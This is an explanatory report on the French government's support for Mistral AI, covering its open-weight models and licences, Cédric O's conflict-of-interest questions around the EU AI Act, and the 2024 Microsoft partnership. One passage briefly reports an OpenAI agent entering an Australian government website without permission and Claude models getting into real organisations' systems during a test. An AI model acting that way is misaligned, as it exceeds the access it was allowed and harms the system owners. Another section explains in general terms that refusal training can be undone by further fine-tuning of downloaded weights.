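# Macron's government and Mistral AI: French state backing for an AI company

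## Mistral's founding, its open-weight models and Macron's early support

Mistral AI is a French company that trains large language models, the type of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 and run it from Paris. The company publishes many of its models for anyone to download, sells access to others over the internet, and adapts models for businesses and governments. It is small compared with its American rivals. A June 2026 article in The Next Web, *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, gives valuations of about €11.7 billion for Mistral and roughly $965 billion for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

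Emmanuel Macron, President of France since 2017, has taken more interest in Mistral than its size would explain, partly because Europe has few alternatives. By early 2025, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*, well-funded AI start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, and Mistral was the only European company that could still plausibly claim to compete with OpenAI and Google. A French government that wanted a domestic developer of large models therefore had little choice about which one to back. Macron also has an economic motive, according to Goldman (2025) in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*. Like many European politicians, he sees AI as a possible cure for years of weak growth.

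Fear of dependence also leads politicians and companies to speak of "AI sovereignty", the aim of not relying on foreign firms or governments for AI, whether as a country or as Europe. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the users had no warning. The French AI and Digital Council responded in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that European states must make control of such dependencies a priority.

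### From a state-backed non-profit to a company

The idea of French state backing predates Mistral. In the summer of 2022, some months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who ran the French health insurer Alan, began telling French computer scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI as it had missed out on the internet. He took a two-page document on the need for an AI non-profit backed by the French state to Xavier Niel, a telecoms billionaire who had invested in Alan.

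He then teamed up with Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and with Lample and Lacroix, from Meta's AI research laboratory. The group dropped the non-profit and started a business. Fortune does not report why, but money is a likely reason, since training large models takes a lot of capital and investors want shares in return. Fortune also does not report that any official saw the document or offered anything in response, so it is evidence of what Samuelian-Werve wanted in 2022, not of a government plan.

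Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, his co-founder at Alan, became advisers to Mistral and major shareholders, as did Cédric O, a former minister under Macron. Alan also took shares and rented Mistral an office in its headquarters building. Samuelian-Werve met Mensch every week to discuss financing, costs and hiring, and he takes credit for bringing in most of Mistral's backers.

He persuaded one of them, the American venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, to lead the first financing of a company that France would later promote as a national champion. In June 2023, about a month after starting work, Mistral raised €105 million in this seed round (a start-up's first large sum from outside investors). Goldman calls it the largest seed round in European history. Other investors followed Lightspeed, often after an introduction from Samuelian-Werve. Fortune counts Index Ventures,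 Kima Ventures and the Lazard banker Philippe Englebert among Mistral's investors and describes Englebert as an early one. Mistral had not yet released a model, so the investors were paying for three researchers with experience at the leading laboratories.

### Macron and Mensch at VivaTech

French policy already favoured such a company. In 2018 Macron launched the country's first national AI strategy, which drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament at the time. The government committed €1.5 billion to it. By 2023 the discussion was about "European champions", companies large enough to compete with the Americans.

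Mensch used that phrase to Macron in June 2023, days after the seed round, at VivaTech, a yearly technology fair in Paris. Macron shared the stage with four entrepreneurs, who could each ask one question, and Mensch went first. According to the translation in French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), he said that France and Europe could not risk depending too much on partners for so important a technology, and asked how they planned to create European champions. He also commented on the EU AI Act, which the European institutions were then negotiating. He said that regulation was necessary, but that on the European Parliament's current course there was "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation".

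In June 2023, when his company was two months old, Mensch asked Macron in a single question for help with growth and for a lighter law. Macron spoke for 16 minutes. He began with the 2018 strategy and its €1.5 billion, and said France was well placed in continental Europe but a little behind the British, who had "managed to have some great champions". The United States and China, he said, were moving much faster than the Europeans. He presented support and regulation as compatible, saying his priority was "to do things at the same time". French Tech Journal summarises his answer as an account of how France meant to support its AI start-ups while developing new rules.

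Macron went on to praise the company often. Goldman writes that Macron has held Mistral up as "a paragon of French ingenuity" and as proof that France can grow technology firms able to compete with Silicon Valley's. This praise probably helped a young business looking for customers, though presidents praise many firms and doing so commits a government to nothing.

### What Mistral publishes and what it keeps

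A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the numbers hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file containing them and a large enough computer can run the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes a customer's prompt and returns the model's output. A developer of open-weight models publishes the model file and the code for running it. Users can then run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and can train it further on their own material.

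Open weights are not the same as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, also requires adequate information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Mistral generally withholds the data and the full training process, according to systems-analysis.ru's wiki entry *Mistral AI*. For Mistral Large 3, a flagship model released in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists published weights but no information on training data. Mensch told Goldman in 2025 that Mistral was "as open as you can be" and that it kept some trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore test a Mistral model but cannot check whether its training text included, for example, copyrighted books or personal data.

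The company's early reputation rests on two models. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, has 7.3 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. In Mistral's own tests, it beat Llama 2 13B, a Meta model nearly twice its size, on every benchmark reported. Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023. It uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains eight sub-networks and a router picks two of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mixtral has about 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the computer must still store all the parameters. In Mistral's report, Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, on most tests. Mistral released both models under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone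 use, change, sell and pass them on if they keep the legal notices.

It did not stick to that licence. The table gives a selection of its releases.

| Model | Release | Public weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | No | Paid service |
| Codestral 22B | May 2024 | Yes | Research and testing only without a paid licence |
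| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | Research and non-commercial use only without a paid licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | Paid service |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | May 2026 | Yes | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence |
| OCR 4 (reads documents) | June 2026 | No | Commercial terms |
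| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | Companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence |

When Mistral released Mistral Large as a closed model, critics said the company had given up its principles. Its later releases do not show a steady retreat from openness. Mistral has mostly given away its small models and attached conditions to its large ones, but it released both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

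Large 4, the current flagship, falls somewhere in between. It has about a trillion parameters and activates 52 billion of them at a time. Mistral offered it as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), Mistral trained it for three more weeks before releasing the weights. Most users may do as they like with it, but a company that sells access to models through an API needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use, which lets Mistral control who else can sell access to its best model. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, notes that this rule also applies to European cloud providers, and that the licence does not settle how freely a product's customers may write their own prompts before it applies.

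Large 4's size also limits who can run it. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors, and even the compressed version needs four processors of that class. That hardware is affordable for a ministry but not for a student who ran Mistral 7B at home.

In the autumn of 2026, Mistral's open models are mainly Large 4, Small 4 and the small Ministral 3 models. Mistral's website labels the document reader OCR 4.1 and the code-completion model Codestral "Premier", while it labels other models with the name of an open licence. Mistral also offers customers models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to its *Models Overview*. It can host these models because their developers published the weights.

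### Mistral's case for openness

For a government, the most persuasive argument for open weights is control. In 2025 Mensch said of the power to switch a model on or off, "You don't want to leave it to another country." The American order of June 2026 gave him an example. A model file on a French server keeps working whatever the US government or Mistral decides. Mistral stopped hosting Mistral 7B in March 2025, but anyone with a copy can still use it. Mensch has also applied the argument to defence, telling a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code for weaknesses because the resulting dependency would be nearly impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases*.

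This argument is right, but it supports open weights in general more than it supports Mistral. DeepSeek's published models are just as hard to switch off, and two Chinese open models outscored Large 4 by 32 points to 26 on the independent Intelligence Index that KIberblick cites. A government needs a further reason to prefer Mistral, such as doubts about what a Chinese developer has trained into a model, or worry about who will supply the next one. Mensch relies on the second reason. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning in October 2026 that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on building the most advanced models. Mistral also depends on a foreign supplier, since it trained Large 4 on 3,800 processors from Nvidia, an American company.

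Inspection is a weaker argument for open weights. Researchers who hold the weights can study a model's internals and test a version that nobody can change without their knowledge. Mistral tells customers that Large 4 has a "clear lineage from inception to release", but they can't verify much of that without the training data. Open weights also don't guarantee quality. The Next Web cites a study by Estonian researchers that found open-weight models were the worst at filtering out Russian disinformation and ranked Mistral's top model around 47th of 60.

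Mensch also argued in July 2026 that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers, because they see the business data that customers feed into their models and later compete with the most successful customers. Stan (2026) notes in *Mistral CEO* that Mensch offered no evidence that providers use customers' data to choose whom to compete with, and that the argument doubles as a pitch for Mistral's products.

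In June 2026 Mensch had gone further and accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for AI regulation to keep others from catching up and so "solidify monopolies", as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports. Mistral repeated the accusation in September, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Regulation could plausibly have this effect, because safety rules bring fixed costs that a giant absorbs more easily than a start-up, and a rule against publishing powerful weights would hurt Mistral's main product without affecting closed services. For the same reasons, Mistral has a commercial interest in playing down the dangers.

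Later events do not fit the accusation well. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standards, an expensive decision that is hard to explain as marketing. The next day Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, discusses the remark alongside recent incidents in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission and Claude models got into real organisations' systems during a test. Some of the fear has a basis if negligence of that kind is the problem.

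### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that the developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can change or withdraw the model the same day. A French ministry can keep running a downloaded model even if a foreign government wants to cut off its access, but a criminal can also keep running one that Mistral wants to withdraw.

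Safeguards do not solve this, because the user can remove them. Training adjusts a model's weights to make it likely to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can undo that adjustment by training the model further on examples of compliance. A private copy also lacks any filters that the developer runs around its hosted version.

When Mistral published Large 4, it acknowledged that it had seen since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. It promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. As KIberblick points out, people who run their own copies will get the improvements only if they install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

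The company's answer is partly technical. In its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests related to hacking, against 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That figure applies to the model as Mistral ships it, but the objection is about what happens after someone retrains it. In August 2026 Mistral also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Mensch says that companies need systems to contain their AI agents and that Mistral gives its customers tools to monitor them. These measures help organisations that want to control their own AI, but they do not restrain a user who intends harm.

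Mensch's better reply is that holding back would achieve little. He told the French inquiry that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same software vulnerabilities as Mythos. Mistral's figures for Large 4 give this some support. On an index of the ability to find, reproduce and patch security flaws, it scores 51%, below the open Chinese models MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%), so an attacker who could not get Large 4 would have alternatives at least as good.

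How long that reply holds depends on Mistral's progress. Large 4 scored 26 on the general index at its release, while the leading closed models scored 58 and 59, so publishing it did not make the strongest abilities available to everyone. But Mensch said in October 2026 that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American companies (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). The scores make that look optimistic, but if he is right, Mistral will soon have to decide whether to publish a model for which attackers have no open substitute.

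## Cédric O, the ethics rules for former ministers and the EU AI Act

Mistral's freedom to publish its models depends partly on the EU AI Act. While the European institutions negotiated the act in 2023, the company's public affairs adviser was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Critics accused him of breaking the ethics rules for former ministers and of using his connections to turn France against strict duties for AI developers. He was probably free to own Mistral shares, but it is harder to establish whether he kept to the limits on lobbying.

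### From Macron's campaign to Mistral

O helped found Macron's party, En Marche, and was treasurer of the 2017 presidential campaign, according to a biography from the PRAIRIE Institute, an AI research centre in Paris. He then advised Macron and the prime minister on digital affairs and the state's shareholdings. In March 2019 he became secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister attached to the economy ministry. He oversaw policy on innovation and start-ups and helped negotiate two European laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. He left the government in May 2022.

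By July he had founded Nopeunteo, a company of which he is the only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. Through this company he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, read out these dates during O's sworn testimony, and O did not dispute them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). The PRAIRIE biography calls him a "non-executive" co-founder, meaning he had no management post.

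Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote that the shares had "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". It did not name the press report behind the figure or give the price O had paid. "Earned" may be the wrong word, because such figures usually come from multiplying a person's shares by the price investors paid in the latest financing, and the holder has the money only after selling. Founders often buy their shares for very little, so a large paper gain within months is normal when a start-up's value rises this fast. The gain means O had a personal stake in how the AI Act treated Mistral, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

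### What the HATVP allowed

A former French minister who wants paid work in a company within three years of leaving office needs an opinion from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which rules on such jobs. O asked for one in the spring of 2022, when he planned to set up a consulting business. The HATVP replied in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), and most of the later argument is about that opinion.

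The HATVP applies two tests, one of which assesses the risk of a criminal offence, *prise illégale d'intérêts*. A former minister commits it by working for, advising or investing in a private company that he supervised, contracted with or gave official advice about during the previous three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. The offence also covers companies closely tied to such a company, for instance by sharing at least 30% of their capital. The HATVP only estimates the risk, and a criminal court would decide whether a former minister had committed the offence.

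For the other test, which is ethical, the HATVP assesses whether the job would harm the dignity of the minister's old office or interfere with the administration's independence and impartiality. The obvious example is a former minister who phones his old officials on behalf of a client.

O's consulting company raised no criminal risk in itself, because he could not have supervised a company that did not yet exist. Its future clients might be a problem, and so might any companies he bought into, and the HATVP told him to be especially careful in the digital sector. It approved the plan with four binding conditions, known as reservations. O had to refrain from:

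- working for, advising or investing in any private company that he had dealt with in office in one of the ways the offence covers, during the previous three years;
- doing any work for the ministry of public accounts until 6 July 2023, or for the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025;
- approaching those ministries, for lobbying or anything else, until the same dates;
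- approaching serving ministers who had been in government with him, or former members of his staff and of some other ministers' staffs who still held public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.

The fourth of these conditions did not stop O from speaking to Macron, because the President is not a member of the Government under the French constitution. None of the conditions mentioned the European Commission or the European Parliament, where much of the AI Act was under negotiation.

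The HATVP also suggested that, for three years, O should consult it before taking on a client or buying shares in the digital sector. This suggestion was not one of the reservations, so it did not bind him. The approval applied only to the consulting business he had described, and any new professional activity would need a new request.

O made such a request in October 2022, to join the board of Atos, a French IT services group. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) rejected it. In 2021 the state had granted Atos subsidies for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. O's office had advised on these subsidies, and his staff had represented the economy ministry at meetings about them. The HATVP saw a substantial risk of the criminal offence and did not go on to the ethical test.

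Refusals like this are rare. Observatoire des multinationales' *Portes tournantes*, a report by a French group that monitors large companies, calculates that 4% of the opinions published since 2019 were refusals, while 83% were approvals with reservations. The HATVP later gave O three approvals with reservations. Two of these allowed him to join the boards of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)), and the digital services company Solocal (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024)). In both cases, the HATVP relied on O's own statement that he had taken no relevant decisions about the company as a minister.

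### Was he allowed to own Mistral shares?

The HATVP's first reservation covers only companies that O had dealt with in office. Mensch and his partners founded Mistral eleven months after O left the government, so he could not have supervised it or advised on its subsidies. Many accounts of the affair describe a wider ban that the HATVP did not impose. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that O could not own shares in the technology sector for three years, and Corporate Europe Observatory makes the same claim. In its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), the HATVP even allowed O to run a company selling educational products and apps in which he would own 49.5%, at a time when a general ban on technology shares would still have been in force.

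Observatoire des multinationales has a better argument. Mistral received public money through Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, and state money was the reason the HATVP had kept O away from Atos. Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reports that Bpifrance took part in both of Mistral's first two financing rounds and kept the amounts confidential. But the offence concerns companies that a minister dealt with in office. O's office had advised on the Atos subsidies while he was a minister, whereas Bpifrance invested in Mistral a year or more after he had left.

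Whether O should have consulted the HATVP before co-founding Mistral is harder to settle. None of the five opinions discussed here mentions Mistral, but the HATVP publishes only some of its opinions and may have given one privately. O could argue that Mistral was a client of the consulting business the HATVP had already approved, and that the approval allowed for buying shares. In that case, the HATVP had only suggested that he consult it. But co-founding a company looks more like a new activity than a consulting job, and a new activity required a new request. O knew the procedure, since he asked the HATVP about the Artefact seat six months after Mistral's founding.

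### O's campaign against the Parliament's text

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. Chatbots like ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well, because the models behind them can be used for many different tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore proposed duties for the developers of such models, then known as foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models.

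As a minister, O had supported regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him at a technology conference in New York in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was willing to accept different rules in Europe and the United States if necessary. In 2023, O, Airbus board chair René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg started an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, which warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. O also said that the Parliament's approach would in effect prohibit large European models, according to AI Business' *France*.

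Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the 2026 inquiry, suggested to Cédric O that his view had changed when he moved to Mistral. He replied that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota). He argued that the law should regulate the uses of a technology and leave the technology itself alone. No law regulates hammers, he said, but the law forbids hitting people with them. He called the original draft of the AI Act "very balanced" and objected only to the later rules on models.

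Someone could support the 2021 draft and oppose the 2023 changes without contradiction. O also criticised the recent decision to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, although those rules would burden his new company, which sells educational AI products to parents. But he told the deputies that the rules he objected to had appeared in September 2023, when the Parliament had adopted its version in June and AI Business had quoted his attack on it before August. In 2022 he also treated a gap between European and American rules as acceptable, and a year later he campaigned on the harm to competitiveness. "Not one iota" is therefore an exaggeration, but that does not prove that his shares changed his mind, since ChatGPT came out between the two statements and made many people reconsider.

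His argument about hammers is weaker than his defence of his record. Chatelain answered, with online platforms in mind, that a hammer does not choose where to strike. Regulating only uses would also leave small companies responsible for things they could not check. A small company that builds a medical product on someone else's model can test the product, but only the developer can disclose how it trained the model and which dangerous abilities it noticed.

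### How much did he influence France?

In September 2023 O joined a committee on generative AI that advised Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne. Mensch was also a member, as were people from Meta, Google and large French companies. Borne had been a minister throughout O's time in government, so he was not allowed to approach her. Giving advice on a committee the government had set up may not count as an approach, and none of the HATVP's five opinions deals with the question. O also spoke publicly against strict regulation, sometimes on the same platform as Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister and another former colleague, according to Observatoire des multinationales. The reservations allowed him to make speeches but not to ask Le Maire for something in private, though outsiders can rarely find out about such conversations.

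France's position hardened in the autumn. French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October, and in November the three governments circulated a joint paper opposing the Parliament's approach. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's abilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first. AI experts replied with an open letter asking governments to regulate the companies instead of letting them regulate themselves (Davies, 2023).

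Corporate Europe Observatory argues that O played an "outsized role" in France's position. Its evidence is mostly about access. Mistral's representatives met the Commission's top digital official, Roberto Viola, little more than two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also went to a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Afterwards Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu's account is good evidence that Macron listened to AI founders, but poor evidence about O in particular.

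Germany reached the same position without Cédric O. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. It argued in lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government took up the argument. France also had other reasons for its position, since Macron wanted European champions before Mistral existed and Mensch had publicly asked him for lighter rules. O probably made it easier for Mistral to get a hearing, but I see little reason to think France would have backed the Parliament's text without him.

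### What the final law requires

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. They rejected the idea of relying on codes of conduct alone, but they also dropped much of what the Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. The law puts general-purpose models into groups with different duties:

| Duty of the developer | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
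|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with 52 billion active parameters, like Large 4, would exceed that threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. Mistral 7B would have needed about 230 trillion, far more than anyone would use to train so small a model. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in early 2024.

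The exemption for open-source models helps Mistral less than the company's open-source reputation might suggest. It applies only to models whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them freely. Apache 2.0 meets that condition, but the more restrictive licence for Large 4 probably does not. Even exempt developers must publish a summary of their training content, which is a sensitive subject for Mistral because it keeps its data private. Mensch said the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets.

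Otherwise he was content, and told Le Monde that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us". Macron had been less satisfied a few days after the deal, when he warned that Europe would have to revisit the rules if they made it lose leaders or pioneers, as reported in Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023).

O still objected in 2026. He told the inquiry that the threshold made no sense, because a powerful model might be used for something as harmless as studying clouds for the weather service. He said Mistral could cope with the rules, but small companies would spend their money on lawyers. However, few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, and those that train below that level avoid the heaviest duties. He was also wrong to say that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation. They must notify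 the Commission, which is a much lighter requirement. He made a better argument that training powerful models will get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will catch smaller companies over time.

### The Senate's accusations and the HATVP file

The dispute reached the French Senate on 20 December 2023, less than two weeks after the deal in Brussels. Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, asked how a former minister with a stake in Mistral could sit on a committee that advised the government on AI. She said O and Mistral had used the committee to weaken France's position on the AI Act, to the benefit of the American technology giants (Sénat, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2023). Others later suspected that Mistral had lobbied partly for Microsoft, with which it was negotiating a partnership at the time, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

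Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers was the HATVP's job. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to everyone concerned and wanted Europe to build its own AI to escape the hold of the American giants. This was a reasonable defence of the policy, but he did not explain why O belonged on the committee.

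Morin-Desailly then charged more specifically that O had not declared his investment in Mistral to the HATVP, which may well be true. She added that the HATVP had warned him against joining Atos "or any other technology company". That claim goes too far, since the HATVP had approved his seat at Artefact six weeks earlier. Barrot had no further turn to speak. Every group except the government's own applauded her, according to the summary in the Sénat's *Questions d'actualité* (2023).

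Electron Libre reported that the HATVP had confirmed opening a file on O. It is not clear how that file ended, or whether it concerned Mistral shares, lobbying or something else. The HATVP approved the Solocal seat in July 2024 and the education company job that September, but it reviewed only those jobs, so the approvals do not clear him over Mistral. When O testified in May 2026, a year after his restrictions expired, neither he nor the deputies mentioned the file.

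## The Microsoft deal of February 2024

In December 2023, Barrot told the Senate that Europe needed its own AI to escape the hold of the American giants. On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft's investment was small, but several members of the European Parliament (MEPs) suspected that Mistral and the French government had deceived them during the negotiations on the AI Act.

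### What Microsoft and Mistral agreed

Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral. Mistral would train and run models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft would offer Mistral's paid models through Azure, and customers could pay for them with money they had already committed to spend on Azure. The two companies would also look into training specialised models for selected customers, including European public bodies.

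Microsoft also invested €15 million (about $16 million). A spokesperson first said the company had taken no stake, but Microsoft later clarified that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to Coulter (2024), in *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal*. A few months earlier, when regulators in Brussels asked about the billions it had invested in OpenAI, Microsoft had stressed that it owned no stake there either, according to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*.

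Microsoft invested through convertible bonds, which start as a loan. When the company next sells shares, the lender gets shares instead of repayment, at the price the new investors pay or somewhat below it. The lender and the company don't have to agree on what a young company is worth, because the new investors will settle the price. The lender's stake is roughly the sum invested divided by the company's valuation after the share sale.

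At Mistral's December 2023 valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's $16 million would have bought 0.8% of the company. The next round, in June 2024, valued Mistral at about $6 billion, a figure the technology site Built In also gives. At that price, Microsoft would have received about 0.27%. Lenders often get a discount, and one of 20% would raise the stake to about 0.33%. The actual terms are confidential, but on these assumptions Microsoft ended up with about 0.3% of Mistral.

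Microsoft's €15 million was an eighth of a €120 million bond issue in which the chipmaker Nvidia also took part, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later published.

### A flagship that the public could not download

On the same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its best model so far, without open weights. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* page roughly supports this, placing it third at release among the 43 models the research group tracked. Customers could use it through Mistral's own platform or Azure. Mistral also offered to install its models, including the weights, on the machines of clients with sensitive data, but only under a contract.

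Many of Mistral's early admirers felt betrayed. "It is so over," wrote one user of an open-source forum, and another wrote "GREED", according to Sifted's *Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024). Forum users also complained that Mistral had removed a line about its commitment to open models from its website. The edit was weak evidence of the company's plans, but that day it seemed to confirm their suspicions.

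The two announcements together did more damage than either would have done alone. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Mistral had warned that "an oligopoly is shaping up" in which all the major companies were American. Now it had chosen not to release its best model openly and was letting Microsoft, a member of that oligopoly, sell it.

The charge of betrayal was still overdone. Sifted points out that Mistral had always planned to sell commercial models alongside its free ones, and it already had a paid model without public weights, Mistral Medium. Andreas Goeldi, an investor at the Swiss firm b2venture, doubted that Mistral would live up to its early idealism, but he also said that companies find it hard to earn money from open source and that Mistral had to charge for something. *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, an analysis by the French foreign policy institute IRIS, also attributes the decision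 to the difficult economics of open, independent AI. Mistral has since published the weights of much stronger models, including Large 3 in December 2025.

Mistral retired Mistral Large in June 2025, according to the company's documentation page *Mistral Large 1.0*. Customers who used the closed model through Azure had no copy of its weights, so they had to switch to another model.

### The MEPs' complaint

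The anger in Brussels was more about the AI Act than open weights. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had led the Parliament's work on the law, was fairly restrained, calling Mistral's lobbying "legitimate but strong" and saying the news showed that the Parliament had been right not to weaken the safety duties for the most powerful models. Coulter and Foo reported for Reuters that he added that the story "will need to be further investigated".

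Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had also worked on the law, went much further. She told Reuters that the talk of European champions seemed to have been "a front" for an American-influenced lobby, and said, "European regulators have been played." Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said the deal raised legitimate questions about how Mistral and the French government had behaved in the negotiations. She wanted an investigation into what she saw as an unprecedented concentration of money and power. Brussels Signal's *MEPs furious as French AI firm teams up with Microsoft* (2024) describes similar anger. Members of the French parliament worried about competition and sovereignty in cloud computing, according to Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal*.

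Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Mistral and the French government asked for lighter rules so that Europe could have AI companies of its own and depend less on the American ones.
2. While they were asking, Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft.
3. Mistral, and perhaps the government, therefore misled lawmakers about who would benefit from lighter rules.

Nobody disputes the lobbying for a lighter law. Mensch had publicly asked Macron for one, and France had signed the joint paper of November 2023. But Mistral had never claimed to do without American money. Lightspeed, an American firm, had led its seed round, and another, Andreessen Horowitz, led the €450 million round of December 2023, which The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024) mentions. Lawmakers could have known about both rounds. Microsoft was a different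 sort of partner, however, because it sold AI itself and was OpenAI's main backer.

### When did the talks begin?

As soon as the news came out, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Mistral had been working on the deal while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. His comment is in the archive of Nexa, an Italian mailing list on internet policy. In June 2024 he reported for MLex that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said the investment talks took "some months of work", which partly answered the question.

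Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, 80 days before Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership. If the companies' talks took two months, they began around Christmas, after the agreement, but if they took three, they began in late November, when France, Germany and Italy had just circulated their paper and the fight over foundation models was at its worst. MLex concluded that the talks and the lobbying overlapped. That is the more natural reading of "some months", but it is an inference because Smith gave no starting date.

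After the agreement of 8 December, member states' governments could still object to the text until their ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024. Even talks that began at Christmas would have overlapped with that period.

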